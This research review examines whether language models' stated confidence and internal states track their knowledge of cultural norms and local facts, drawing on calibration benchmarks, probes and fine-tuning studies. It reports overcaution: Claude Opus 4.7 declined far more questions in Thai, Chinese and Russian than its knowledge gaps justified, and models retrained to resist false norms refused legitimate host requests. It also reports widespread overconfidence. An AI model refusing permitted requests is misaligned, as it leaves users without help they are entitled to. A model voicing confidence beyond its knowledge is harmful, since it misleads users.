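*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 questions in 11 languages, including English, Chinese, Thai and Malay. Native speakers wrote the questions from local sources such as reference works, official websites and forums, and each question has one short, checkable answer. Each model answered every question five times, in the question's language. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers. It was also one of the models tested, but its grades matched those of human graders on 98% of 600 sampled answers.

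The 186 questions about social norms and customs also ask for facts. A model can know the name of a mourning custom without knowing how people would react to a guest who ignored it.

Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 67.9% of the questions correctly, GPT-5.5 answered 55.1%, and the two weakest models answered 24.9%. To measure confidence, Chen and colleagues used a separate prompt in which they asked the models for a number from 0 to 100 and told them to watch for blind spots in their knowledge of other cultures and not to overstate what they knew. Even so, most of the models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they reported more than 90% confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy (ECE) was 34.1 points for GPT-5.2, 39.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68.2 for Qwen3-Next. Chen and colleagues call GPT-5.2's calibration reasonable, but an average gap of a third of the scale is large.

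These figures pool all 11 languages, so they do not directly show whether confidence falls in the languages where a model knows less. If a model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence can be roughly estimated by adding its accuracy and its ECE. For DeepSeek-V3.2, this gives 39.0 + 58.9, or about 98%. The model's scores ranged from 55.7 in Portuguese to 21.8 in Japanese, but with an average that high, its confidence could hardly have fallen with them. GPT-5.2's estimated average is 79%, so its confidence could have varied more. The same calculation gives 107% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is impossible. That model must have been less accurate in the confidence test than in the main one, or underconfident on some answers. The same could be true of the other models, so their estimates are rough too.

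The most common mistake, making up nearly half of the wrong answers, was misidentifying a custom, belief or symbol, often because the model identified the region or topic correctly but picked something more familiar worldwide. This may explain why confidence stays so high, since the answer is plausible and nothing in it shows that it is a substitute.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly might give a better warning than its stated confidence. Chen and colleagues drew up to 32 answers to each question, then counted the questions with at least one right answer and those with only right answers. The gap between the two counts grew with the number of answers. Some growth is inevitable, since a model that is right half the time on a question will almost certainly give at least one right and one wrong answer in 32 tries. But the gap shows that models often change their answers between runs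 while reporting a level of confidence that would suit an answer that never changed. Agreement between runs could itself serve as a confidence score. Chen and colleagues did not test how well this would separate right answers from wrong ones, and it could not catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

A model that recognized a gap in its knowledge could also look up the answer. With a standard web search, GPT-5.2 and Doubao 2.0 Lite gained only 4 to 5 points, and DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 18.5%. (That is less than half its score in the main test, so this experiment probably used harder questions or stricter scoring.) Search is difficult partly because local facts often appear only in local sources. Chen and colleagues found direct evidence in English for just 43 of the 913 non-English questions. Because search closes few of these gaps, users still need a warning.

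### Does declining more often help?

Most of the models in *MSQA* almost never declined to answer. Anthropic's two Claude models declined much more often, and the newer one declined more than twice as often as the older one.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when it answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 29.6% | 2.6% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 43.2% | 1.7% | 56.1% |
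| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 34.1% | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5% | 21.7% | 38.8% | 64.5% |

Opus 4.7 declined to answer 21 more questions per hundred than Opus 4.6, and gave 12.4 fewer wrong answers and 8.6 fewer right ones. If it would otherwise have answered as Opus 4.6 did, about 59% of the extra answers it withheld would have been wrong, compared with 41% of all the answers Opus 4.6 attempted. Declining more often therefore worked better than withholding answers at random, but users lost about two right answers for every three wrong ones they avoided.

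This comparison is only suggestive, because the two models may differ in more than how often they decline to answer. Opus 4.7 may give fewer wrong answers partly because it has knowledge that Opus 4.6 lacks, even if it is no better at detecting the limits of its knowledge. A clean test would make one model answer every question, then count how many of the answers it would have withheld were wrong.

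The results by language suggest that the added caution was crude. Chen and colleagues score each language by combining the share of all questions a model answered correctly with the share of attempted questions it answered correctly. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, this score fell from 51.0 to 16.9 in Thai, from 43.9 to 11.3 in Chinese and from 59.0 to 30.8 in Russian, but rose from 50.0 to 67.3 in Portuguese. The score equals twice the number of right answers divided by the sum of all questions and attempted questions, so it can be used to estimate roughly how many questions the model declined. Opus 4.7 seems to have declined most of the questions in Thai, Chinese and Russian and perhaps a fifth of those in the other languages, close to the overall rate at which Opus 4.6 declined questions.

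Nearly all the extra caution was therefore in three languages, and it did not match the gaps in the model's knowledge. Opus 4.6 had done as well in Thai as in Portuguese. The "declined" label also covers incomplete replies, so a technical fault could have caused some of the drop. Whatever the cause, a Thai user would have learned little from the refusals about which questions were hard for the model.

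### Korean facts and weaker languages

Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025) give a second measurement within one culture in *KoSimpleQA*. They asked open models 938 factual questions about Korea, such as whose portrait is on the 50,000-won note. The best model, from the Korean company Naver, got 31.6% right. Across the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, EXAONE, Kanana and VARCO models, the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, ran from 64.1 to 92.2 points on the questions they attempted.

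Two sizes of Gemma 3 had nearly the same average confidence, although the larger model answered more than four times as many questions correctly. The version with 4 billion parameters was right 6.6% of the time and had an ECE of 92.2, which puts its average confidence near 99%. The version with 27 billion parameters was right 28.3% of the time, and its average confidence was about 98%.

Both benchmarks make models look somewhat worse than they would in ordinary use, because their makers selected for difficulty. Ko and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of four strong models had failed it. Chen and colleagues sent questions back for review if test models answered them too easily. Suppose a model answers 100 questions at 80% confidence and gets 80 right. If a filter removes 60 of the questions it got right, it will be right on only 20 of the remaining 40, so its accuracy drops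 to 50% while its confidence stays at 80%. But filtering can't plausibly explain the small Gemma model's result. If that model had been well calibrated at 99% confidence, the filter would have had to discard about 99 of every 100 draft questions to leave it with 93% of its answers wrong.

Part of the problem is language rather than culture. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) compares answers to the same exam questions in several languages. GPT-4o's confidently worded answers were wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin, and the error rate was higher than in English in every other language tested.

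*Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) finds that open models such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 have larger calibration errors in languages with little training text. Their confidence in those languages is also worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. In one comparison the AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.60, and in another from 0.63 to 0.51, which is barely better than guessing. A user writing in such a language gets more wrong answers and a confidence score that is less useful for spotting them.

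### Moral questions without one right answer

For moral questions on which people disagree, researchers compare how much a model's answers vary with how much people's do.

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas such as whether to kill a gang leader when that is the only way to save hostages. They asked about each dilemma 60 times, varying the wording and the order of the options, and recorded how often each model chose to break the moral rule. They also put 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people. People were divided on 60% of these dilemmas, with between 30% and 70% choosing to break the rule. The Claude 4.5 and GPT models gave similarly divided answers on at most 20%. Sauter and Schirmer describe these models as overconfident and suggest that values training may have penalized noncommittal answers.

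The study mainly tested how added details change a judgment. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule when the prompt described the victims' suffering, spelled out the benefits or made the victim a relative. The benefits had the largest effect on most models, but people reacted most strongly when a relative was involved. So a model that matched how divided people were on the plain version of a dilemma could still fail to match them once the user added personal details.

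Frequent divided answers do not by themselves show good judgment. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, two small older models, gave divided answers about as often as people did. But when Sauter and Schirmer sorted the dilemmas by whether people favoured breaking the rule, opposed it or were divided, these models matched people on only 30% to 35% of them, about the same as random guessing among the three categories. Claude 3 Haiku matched people more often, on 45% of the dilemmas, and gave divided answers on half.

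"Overconfident" is not quite the right word, however, because the prompts asked what to do, not what people would say, and one person who faced the same dilemma 60 times would probably also give much the same answer each time. A firm view is a fault only if the user takes it for a description of local opinion, which is what an employee needs when asking how a manager will react. The human sample also provides little evidence about differences between societies, since 86% of the respondents had a European background.

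*Whose Norms?* comes closer to the right test because it had models answer as people with different backgrounds. Each item set a cultural norm against a personal preference, and the paper tested whether a model's answers varied most on the items where people's answers varied most. The highest correlation was only 0.24, for a GPT model.

Models track human disagreement better in some other fields. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 13 models and a group of human coders labelled the same texts. Where the coders disagreed, the models disagreed with one another more, and most models also changed their own labels more often when the prompt changed. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) let models answer "hard to say". Most models' disagreements with human annotators came from choosing that option when the annotator took a side, so these models were too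 hesitant rather than too sure. They also tended to hesitate on the same topics as the annotators.

Models in the moral dilemmas had no middle option, which may account for some of their apparent certainty. But models don't always choose a middle option when it is available and correct. The etiquette benchmark *NormAd* (2024) includes stories in which nobody either follows or breaks a norm. People correctly labelled 98% of these as neutral, while models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 averaged 42%, even with the relevant rule in the prompt. The paper suggests overconfidence as a possible cause, though these models also generally tended to agree, which would push them towards "acceptable".

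### Measuring consensus without an answer key

Anthropologists use cultural consensus theory to estimate how far a group shares a set of beliefs. It works somewhat like marking an exam after losing the answer key. Students who know the material will give similar answers, while students who guess will agree with others only by chance. The teacher can therefore use the pattern of agreement to work out the probable answers and which students knew them.

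The researcher first calculates the correlation between every pair of respondents' answers, then looks for the single pattern that accounts for as much of this agreement as possible. With N respondents, the strength of the consensus is

VE = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_N)

where the λs are the eigenvalues of the table of correlations, numbers that give the strength of each independent pattern in it, and λ₁ is the largest. If all respondents answer alike, VE is 1. If their answers are unrelated, it is 1/N. Each respondent's fit with the main pattern gives a "competence" score, and the group's consensus answer to a question is the average of all answers weighted by competence. The word is technical here. A dissenter who understands the culture perfectly well gets a low score.

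Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied the theory to World Values Survey answers from ten countries. They asked ten models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama and Qwen, to answer for each country under six different prompts. They treated the 60 sets of answers for each country as a community of respondents and compared that community's consensus with the consensus among the country's people. The table gives results for six of the 12 topics. The ranges cover the averages for five ethnically diverse countries and five more homogeneous ones.

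| Topic | Questions where the models' consensus matched people's | Models' VE minus people's VE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corruption | 80–88% | +0.12 to +0.23 |
| Religious values | 80–100% | +0.17 to +0.18 |
| Science and technology | 36–48% | +0.15 to +0.20 |
| Economic values | 28–32% | +0.08 to +0.14 |
| Happiness and well-being | 36–44% | −0.31 to −0.03 |
| Ethical values and norms | 34–50% | −0.22 to −0.10 |

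On corruption and religion, the models usually matched the local consensus but agreed with one another more than people did. A user would learn the majority view but underestimate how many neighbours reject it. On science and the economy, the models agreed with one another on answers that mostly differed from the local consensus, so checking one model's answer against another's would give a user false reassurance.

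The pattern was reversed for ethical values and norms, the topic closest to the employee's question. The models' consensus there was usually wrong, but it was also weaker than people's. Disagreement between models could therefore serve as a warning on this topic, although it would not show whether the models lacked knowledge or were reflecting real divisions.

The variation comes from using ten models and six prompts, so it does not measure the confidence of any single model. Each model could give its answer on ethics with complete confidence while contradicting the others. Half the models also belong to the Qwen family, so some of their agreement may reflect shared training.

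### An unclear question or an ignorant model?

A model may be unsure because it doesn't know the local norm, because people disagree about it, or because the employee hasn't said where the office is. In the last case, it should ask. But if it knows the office is in Laos and doesn't know the norm there, more details from the employee won't help.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested whether models can distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones that they can't answer. Their benchmark, UA-Bench, has more than 3,500 questions on general knowledge and mathematics, none chosen to test cultural norms. A model can answer, report that the question is ambiguous or incomplete, or report that the answer is beyond it. It should report ambiguity or incompleteness when a question has no single answer. It should report that the answer is beyond it when the question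 is answerable but the model fails it, so the correct response to the same question can differ between models.

Ren and colleagues scored models from 0 to 100 on each label, with a high score for using it where it applies and seldom elsewhere. On questions requiring knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72 at recognizing flawed questions but 29 at recognizing its own ignorance. Qwen3-8B scored 70 and 4. GPT-4o, at 78 and 67, and Claude Sonnet 4, at 74 and 67, did best among the 18 models. Models that reasoned at length before answering often did worse. On mathematics, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B was slightly more accurate than the ordinary version, but it scored 0 at recognizing its own failures, while the ordinary version scored 85. Ren and colleagues suspect that training on solvable problems teaches a model to expect a solution, so it calls the question flawed when it can't find one.

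One example is a question about a joke that someone removed from Wikipedia's article on dragons on a leap day before 2008. The question has a definite answer, but models that did not know it called the question vague. The cultural equivalent would be telling the employee in Laos that "it depends on your workplace" and asking for details. The employee would supply them, and the model would still not know the norm. Models also made the opposite mistake. When a question left out information they needed, they said they lacked the knowledge to answer. In the cultural case, the employee might give up on a model that could have answered well if it had asked which country they were in.

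UA-Bench gives the same label to questions with missing details and questions on which people's experiences differ. A cultural version would have to separate them, because the model needs to ask the user a question only when details are missing. *BASIL* (2025), a study of how models change their judgments under pressure from users, takes situations from *NormAd*, leaves out the country to create uncertainty, and then supplies the country as evidence. An evaluator could adapt this method by showing a model the same situation without a country, with a country whose norm the model knows, and with one whose norm it gets wrong, then checking whether its explanation for its doubt changes accordingly.

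Training can help a model recognize its own ignorance. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 5,000 mathematics problems, some of which they rewrote to be too hard or to lack a necessary fact. They rewarded the model for answering correctly or for correctly explaining why it could not answer. Its score for recognizing its ignorance rose from 23 to 54 on mathematics and from 8 to 21 on general knowledge, with no loss of accuracy. Because the gain was smaller outside mathematics, it is doubtful how much would carry over to cultural norms.

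### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare a model's stated confidence about each society's norms with its error against survey data from that society. That comparison would answer the question directly for norms, and the studies of facts, moral dilemmas and unanswerable questions can't replace it.

*Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) comes closest to testing this. It studied JEV, a TypeSafe model that returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. JEV answered 24 questions about values as 12 Saudi and 12 American characters, in Arabic and in English. On a scale from 0 to 1, its confidence was 0.09 lower in Arabic than in English, but only 0.02 lower for Saudi characters than for American ones, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. If JEV knows less about Saudi values than American ones, its confidence was hardly lower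 as a result.

JEV's lower confidence in Arabic did not come with a larger error either. Asseri and Asseri compared the differences between JEV's Saudi and American answers with the differences between the two countries' published scores on six dimensions of culture. In English, the mismatch was 62% of the size of the published differences, and in Arabic it was 60%. But the published scores come from different periods and from samples that do not match, so they are a poor measure of what Saudis think today. Asseri and Asseri suggest comparing JEV's answers with the actual spread of Saudi survey answers next. They also found that JEV's confidence tended to change with the language of the instructions rather than the language of the questions.

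Eriksson and colleagues measured models' errors on everyday norms separately for each society, which provides much of the data a fuller test would need. An evaluator could repeat the exercise and ask each model for a range that it estimates is 80% likely to contain each of a society's average ratings. If a model's confidence follows its knowledge, about 80% of the averages should fall inside its ranges in every society, not just overall, after allowing for survey noise. The ranges should also be wider where its errors are larger. Asking separately how much individual ratings vary within each society would show whether the model can tell a divided society from one it knows little about.

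## Do a model's internal states register unfamiliar cultural ground?

Most models report high confidence even on cultural questions they get wrong, so asking them how confident they are reveals little. The numbers a model computes while producing an answer may still contain a signal that it lacks the relevant knowledge, even when the answer doesn't show it. Researchers need the model's weights to look for this signal. The leading commercial developers keep their weights private, so this work covers open models, most of them fairly small.

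### How a linear probe works

A language model reads a prompt in pieces called tokens and keeps a list of numbers for each one, usually a few thousand long. Every layer of the network updates the list, and the list for one token after one layer is called a hidden state. The hidden state of the prompt's last token is especially useful because the model has processed the whole question by that point and uses this state to produce the first word of its answer.

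A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from a hidden state. To build one for unknown facts, a researcher puts many questions to a model, checks the answers, and labels each question 1 if the model knows the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The researcher then runs every question through the model again, stops before the first word of the answer, and records the hidden state h, with entries h₁ to h_d. The probe gives each question a score:

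score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

The researcher chooses the weights w and the constant b to bring the scores as close as possible to the labels:

minimize Σ (label − score)² + λ Σ w²

The λ term penalizes large weights. Without it, a probe with thousands of weights could memorize a few thousand questions. Finally, the researcher uses the probe to score questions left out of its training and calculates the AUROC, with the known questions as the positive cases. Researchers usually repeat this for every layer, because information can be easier to read halfway through the network than at the end.

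If the questions a model can't answer happen to be longer, a probe that detects length will seem to detect ignorance. Researchers therefore compare probes with classifiers given only the length or the words of each question. Even a sound probe shows only that the information is present in the model's internal states, and the model may not use it when it answers.

### Probes for unknown facts

Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, tested five open models on 791,060 facts about Arab culture from Arabic Wikipedia. Another language model wrote an Arabic and an English question for each fact, and each tested model answered every question eight times. A fact counted as known if at least three quarters of the answers were right, weakly known if at least a quarter were, and unknown otherwise.

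The share of facts that were unknown ranged from 67% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B in English to 93% for Llama-3.1-8B in Arabic. Even among the most popular tenth of the facts, at least 58% were unknown to every model. Largely the same facts were unknown to models from different companies. For any two of these models, the facts unknown to both made up 75% to 91% of those unknown to either, so a second model would seldom supply a fact that the first lacked. Some overlap is inevitable when most facts are unknown, but every pair overlapped more than chance would produce.

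The researchers trained probes on three of the models to distinguish known facts from unknown ones, using 5,000 facts for each model. Half were known, and half were facts the model had never answered correctly in eight tries. At the best layer, the AUROC was 0.95 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.89 for Gemma-4-31B. Classifiers given only the length of the question or the popularity of the fact reached at most 0.60. When the researchers matched known and unknown questions by length, the probe for Gemma-4-31B still reached 0.83.

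Another of their controls is weaker than it looks. A probe on the last token's state before the first layer scored about 0.5, no better than guessing, but every prompt ends with the same marker, so that state can't contain anything about the question. Aijaz and colleagues do not report a classifier given the question's words or topic. Their probes may partly have learned that some kinds of question are hard for the model, such as those asking for exact dates.

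A probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly may be relying on features of the prompt, such as the question's category. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe of the model's hidden state with classifiers that saw only such features. Using the hidden state improved predictions by about 3 percentage points at most, and made them slightly worse for obscure questions.

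The probes for Arab culture also had an easier task than they would face in use, because the researchers left out weakly known facts, which are the hardest to classify. The AUROC fell as the models grew, so the result may not hold for much larger ones. Still, a working probe would be practical, because once trained it needs no answer key. Aijaz and colleagues also propose a test that needs less computation: sample one answer from the model and treat the fact as unknown if the answer is wrong. This test identified unknown facts with 91% to 97% precision, but it can only be used by someone who already has the right answer.

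### From the hidden state to the answer

How often the models' answers included an admission of ignorance depended heavily on the language. The table gives the share of unknown facts for which at least one of a model's eight answers included such an admission.

| Model | Arabic | English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.5% | 5.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 5.5% | 0.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.7% | 0.1% |
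| Qwen3.6-35B | 70.1% | 21.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 15.7% | 9.6% |

The researchers searched for only 13 phrases, so part of the gap could come from English admissions of ignorance that were worded differently. But the search would have had to miss a great many of these to explain the tenfold difference in Llama. Llama gives far fewer warnings when asked about Arab culture in English than in Arabic, even though it lacks most of the facts in both languages. English answers from both Gemma models almost never contained an admission of ignorance, although a probe could detect the missing knowledge from the models' hidden states.

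The length of a model's reasoning is another unused sign of unfamiliar ground. Gemma-4-12B averaged 1,062 reasoning tokens on unknown facts in Arabic and 561 on known ones, and gpt-oss-120B averaged 412 and 210. Qwen3.6-35B showed no such difference. The extra reasoning rarely helped, since at least 98.8% of the reasoning about unknown facts in all three models came before a wrong answer.

Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, found a related signal in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. They asked factual questions in eight languages, some of which rested on a false premise, such as the question of when Google released ChatGPT. Probes could distinguish the false-premise questions from the others, and a probe trained in one language also worked in other languages, best in the middle and upper-middle layers. A probe trained in English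 was right 89% of the time in English and 79% in Khmer.

The models made poor use of this information when they answered. Qwen2.5-7B answered only 20% of the false-premise questions correctly in Vietnamese, but 44% after a hint that the premise might be false. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models underuse the information in their internal states. The hint is an imperfect test of that conclusion, because a model told to suspect a premise will probably reject some true ones too, and the comparison covers only false-premise questions. In Lao, the hint raised the score only from 0.7% to 2.0%, so the model had little information for the hint to bring out.

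### Does a probe add anything to the output?

Before choosing an answer, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and these probabilities may contain most of what a probe would find. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered yes every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, which looks like hidden knowledge.

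But the gap between the model's own probabilities for "yes" and "no" separated valid from invalid conclusions almost as well, at 0.89. The gap favoured "yes" more strongly when the conclusion was valid, but the model answered "yes" every time. Moving the cut-off raised its accuracy from 50% to 81% without using hidden states. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's advantage shrank to less than 0.01.

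The results are similar for detecting errors. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to information from the output raised the AUROC by 0.002 to 0.06 in a Qwen model and a Llama model. The smallest gains were on a task where the output information alone already detected errors almost perfectly.

None of these tasks concerned culture, and all had short answers. When a model writes three paragraphs of advice about a manager, there is no single pair of probabilities to compare. A developer could create such a pair by having the model answer a yes-or-no question in the background, such as whether people in Thailand accept public correction of a superior. Anyone who proposes a probe for norms should show that it works better than comparing those probabilities.

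### Confidence in the middle layers

In another approach, *Beyond the Final Layer* applied the network's output step to the hidden state after every layer, which gives the probability that each layer would assign to the final answer. In English, these probabilities became steadily better calibrated with depth, but in most other languages they were best calibrated in the late middle of the network, from about layer 24 of 32 in Llama 3, and then got worse. The paper suggests that training mostly on English text has shaped the last layers to suit English output. The evidence fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

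The paper then averaged the probabilities from the best-calibrated layers for each language. On translated exam questions, this cut Llama 3's expected calibration error (ECE) from 22.4 to 6.0 points and raised its AUROC from 0.64 to 0.73. For Aya, a model built for many languages, the ECE fell from 24.4 to 11.4 points while the AUROC stayed at 0.68, so its confidence matched its accuracy more closely overall but was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

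This is progress on input shift, because an exam question has the same right answer in every language and only its form changes. The correction applies to a whole language, so Algerians and Saudis who write in Arabic get the same one, and a Nigerian who writes in English gets the one for English. Choosing the layers also requires questions with known right answers in each language.

### What changes when the prompt names a country

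For norms, the most detailed evidence about hidden states comes from the three open models that Arif and colleagues tested, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B. The researchers recorded each model's state just before its answer to each scenario, first with no country in the prompt and then with the country named. They measured the movement as

shift = ‖h_country − h_none‖ / ‖h_none‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. A shift of 0.4 means that naming the country changed the state by 40% of its original length.

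In all three models, naming the United States in the prompt shifted the internal state less, on average, than naming any of the other 74 countries. The shift was between 52% and 73% of the average for countries outside the English-speaking group. The shifts for Canada and the United Kingdom were among the four smallest in every model, but New Zealand's was only the 31st smallest in Gemma. So when the prompt names no country, a model's state is closer, on average, to its state for the United States than to its state for any other country tested. This fits the American default that most of the newer models showed when they rated everyday norms.

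The further a country's name moved the model's internal state, the more naming the country improved the match between the advice and the documented norms. The correlations across countries were .56 for Llama, .49 for Gemma and .65 for Qwen, and they remained between .40 and .59 without the five English-speaking countries.

The states also contain some information about which cultures resemble each other. The states for two countries tend to be similar when their people give similar answers in the World Values Survey, with correlations of .34, .28 and .52. Controlling for geography lowered the correlations to .25, .23 and .44.

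### Could the shift serve as a warning score?

The shift measures distance from the default country, not whether the model has the right norm for the named one. An outdated stereotype of Japan could move the model's state as far as an accurate picture would. A developer who had the model warn the user whenever a country's name caused a large shift therefore couldn't rely on those warnings to identify wrong norms.

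The correlations do not solve this problem, because they concern how much naming a country improves the advice, while a warning should depend on the errors that remain. Suppose naming one country raises the share of good advice from 30% to 60%, and naming another raises it from 60% to 65%. The first country probably has the larger shift, because its improvement is 30 points rather than 5. But the remaining error rates are 40% and 35%, so users in both countries need warnings about equally often.

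A related measure even suggests the opposite. Arif and colleagues measured how much the direction of each country's shift differed from the others. Models gave slightly better advice about countries with more distinctive shifts, with correlations between .26 and .31. A distinctive shift is therefore weak evidence that the model knows something about the country.

The shift might be more useful when the user has not named a country. A system could guess a likely country from the language or currency, add it to the prompt and measure how far the model's internal state shifts. A large shift would suggest that the answer depends on the country, so the model should ask the user which one. The shift would need to be large for a question about correcting a manager and small for one about formatting a spreadsheet. The published correlations compare averages for whole countries, so they don't show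 whether this would work for single questions.

### When a prompt states a false norm

When Arif and colleagues put a false claim about a country in the prompt, such as that people in Thailand generally criticize others directly, only 18% of Llama's advice, 16% of Gemma's and 43% of Qwen's still followed the real norm. Advice that did not follow the real norm expressed doubt about the false one in only 5%, 8% and 14% of cases, respectively. Given only the country, Llama answered that it is polite in Sweden to decline a second helping, but it answered that this is impolite when the prompt included the opposite claim.

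The models retained the right answer after reading the false sentence. The researchers blocked Llama and Gemma from using that sentence's hidden states while writing. In scenarios where a model had given the right advice from the country alone, this raised the share of good advice from 26% to 89% in Llama and from 18% to 86% in Gemma. Blocking just four of Llama's 32 layers, or six of Gemma's 48, produced most of this effect. Qwen's design does not allow such blocking, so the researchers overwrote the sentence's hidden states early in the network, which raised the share from 53% to 93%.

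Whether a model's advice followed the claim depended largely on how the prompt presented it. The table shows how often the advice still followed the real norm.

| Model | Claim credited to a guide to local customs | Claim with no source | Claim passed on as hearsay | Claim that the user then doubts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 6.5% | 18.0% | 30.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemma | 7.5% | 15.2% | 45.0% | 59.5% |
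| Qwen | 5.0% | 48.0% | 86.0% | 91.0% |

The model is least able to reject claims that come with a source attached. This is a problem for systems that look up local customs on the web, because they give the model claims in that form.

### A weak signal of conflict

If a model compares a stated norm with what it knows about the country, its hidden state should contain some trace of the comparison. Arif and colleagues looked for one by running each scenario with the country and the norm, with each of them alone, and with neither:

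interaction = h_both − h_country − h_norm + h_neither

If the country and the norm affected the model's internal state independently, their effects would add up and the interaction would be zero. The researchers calculated the interaction for true and false norms and found the direction in which the two differed on average. A scenario's conflict signal is how far its interaction extends in that direction.

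At the best layer, the signal separated false norms from true ones with an AUROC of .69 in Llama, .67 in Gemma and .85 in Qwen. It was worse at predicting whether a model would resist a false norm, at .575 in Llama and Gemma and .731 in Qwen. All three models register some conflict, but the signal predicts their advice much better than chance only in Qwen.

A probe trained on the outcome predicted resistance before the model wrote a word, with AUROCs of .79, .84 and .92. Classifiers that used only the words of the prompt reached .65 to .68. The probe would make a poor warning system for users because it predicts what the model will do, not whether the norm is true. A good predictor also may not control the behaviour. In Qwen, a single feature of the hidden state predicted resistance with an AUROC above .8, but artificially activating it made the model resist only about 3 points more often.

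The conflict signal also has a limit that better measurement can't remove. It compares a claim with the model's own picture of a country, so if that picture is wrong, the signal will flag a user's accurate description of a local custom.

### Training models to resist false norms

Arif and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on scenarios from 67 countries and held out eight others, including Egypt, India and Japan. Training the models to give the documented advice for a named country improved that advice by 5 to 12 points for the training countries. But it also made them more likely to accept false norms, which they now resisted only 4% to 15% of the time.

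Adding examples in which the right response corrects a false norm raised resistance to 85–92%, and to 86–93% in the held-out countries. It also raised the conflict signal's AUROC for separating false norms from true ones to .95, .94 and .98. The researchers conclude that the models learned a general way of handling claims about norms.

Another result for Llama casts doubt on whether the model was checking claims against information about each country. When the prompt named no country, the retrained Llama still followed 80% of the true norms and resisted 80% of the false ones. But a claim such as "people criticize each other directly" is neither true nor false until a country is specified. Llama was probably using clues in the scenarios or in the wording of the norms, all of which a language model had written.

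The retrained Llama also gave the documented advice 64% of the time when the prompt included neither a country nor a norm, up from 43% before training. Naming the country added about 6 points, down from 16 before training. Much of what Llama learned therefore seems to be a new default that happens to suit this benchmark.

After the training, the models followed true norms 5 to 7 points less often. They also more often refused genuine requests, such as a host asking a guest to keep their shoes on in a country where people usually take them off. The share of answers that respected such requests fell from 75% to 26% in Llama, from 84% to 36% in Gemma and from 84% to 21% in Qwen. Training Llama on examples of these requests raised its share to 100% and lowered its resistance to false norms in named countries by only about 3 points.

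### Why a probe for norms is harder to build

A probe for unknown facts learns from thousands of questions whose answers someone has marked right or wrong. Arif and colleagues also use binary labels for norms in their experiments. No published study appears to have trained a probe on graded ratings of norms.

Right-or-wrong labels can mislead when ratings are graded. Suppose people in one society rate a behaviour at +0.1 on the survey's scale from −2.5 to +2.5, and a model estimates −0.1. The estimate has the wrong sign but is off by only 0.2. If the true rating is +2.3 and the model estimates +0.3, the sign is right but the estimate is off by 2 points. A probe trained on whether a model's estimates have the right sign would learn to flag the first error but not the second, which is much larger.

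Training the probe to predict the size of the model's error would be better. The everyday-norms survey has 13,500 average ratings to compare with a model's estimates. The researcher would have to test the probe on societies and scenarios left out of its training, because it could otherwise do well by learning only that models' estimates are poor for norms about talking. Survey noise would also limit how precisely the error can be measured. If individual ratings in a society have a standard deviation of 1.3, the average of 54 people's ratings has a standard error of 1.3 / √54, or about 0.18 points.

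Disagreement within a society causes a separate problem. Suppose half the people in an office accept public correction, and a model that reflects this says it is acceptable in four of eight answers. The rule that Aijaz and colleagues used for facts would classify this norm as weakly known, even though the model has it right. A probe trained on such labels would fail to distinguish divided societies from unfamiliar ones.

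Even with perfect labels, a probe may fail because the hidden states may not contain the information it needs. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* notes that a model's own processing determines whether it refuses or makes something up, so its state must encode that choice. Whether an answer is correct depends on the world, and the model need not represent it. A question about an obscure Arab poet at least contains a rare name, and the state may reflect how little the model has seen about it. But a question about correcting one's manager contains only common words, and the model has a well-learned answer that is wrong in some places. If employees in Vientiane and Utrecht type the same sentence and neither names a country, the hidden states are identical, so a probe cannot distinguish the employee who needs a warning from the one who doesn't.

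## Can out-of-distribution detection notice a change of norms?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors score how different an input is from the training data. Unlike a probe, which learns from thousands of questions labeled right or wrong, they need no labels. A developer could run one on every message in every country and have the model add a flag whenever the score is high. Engineers designed these methods to catch inputs that a network never learned to handle, such as a photo of a plane given to a network that sorts cats from dogs. Most tests use images or general text, so they provide only indirect evidence about norms.

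### What the detectors compute

The simplest detector uses the highest output probability. If a model sorts behaviours into "acceptable" and "unacceptable", the score is the larger of its two probabilities:

confidence = max_y p(y | x)

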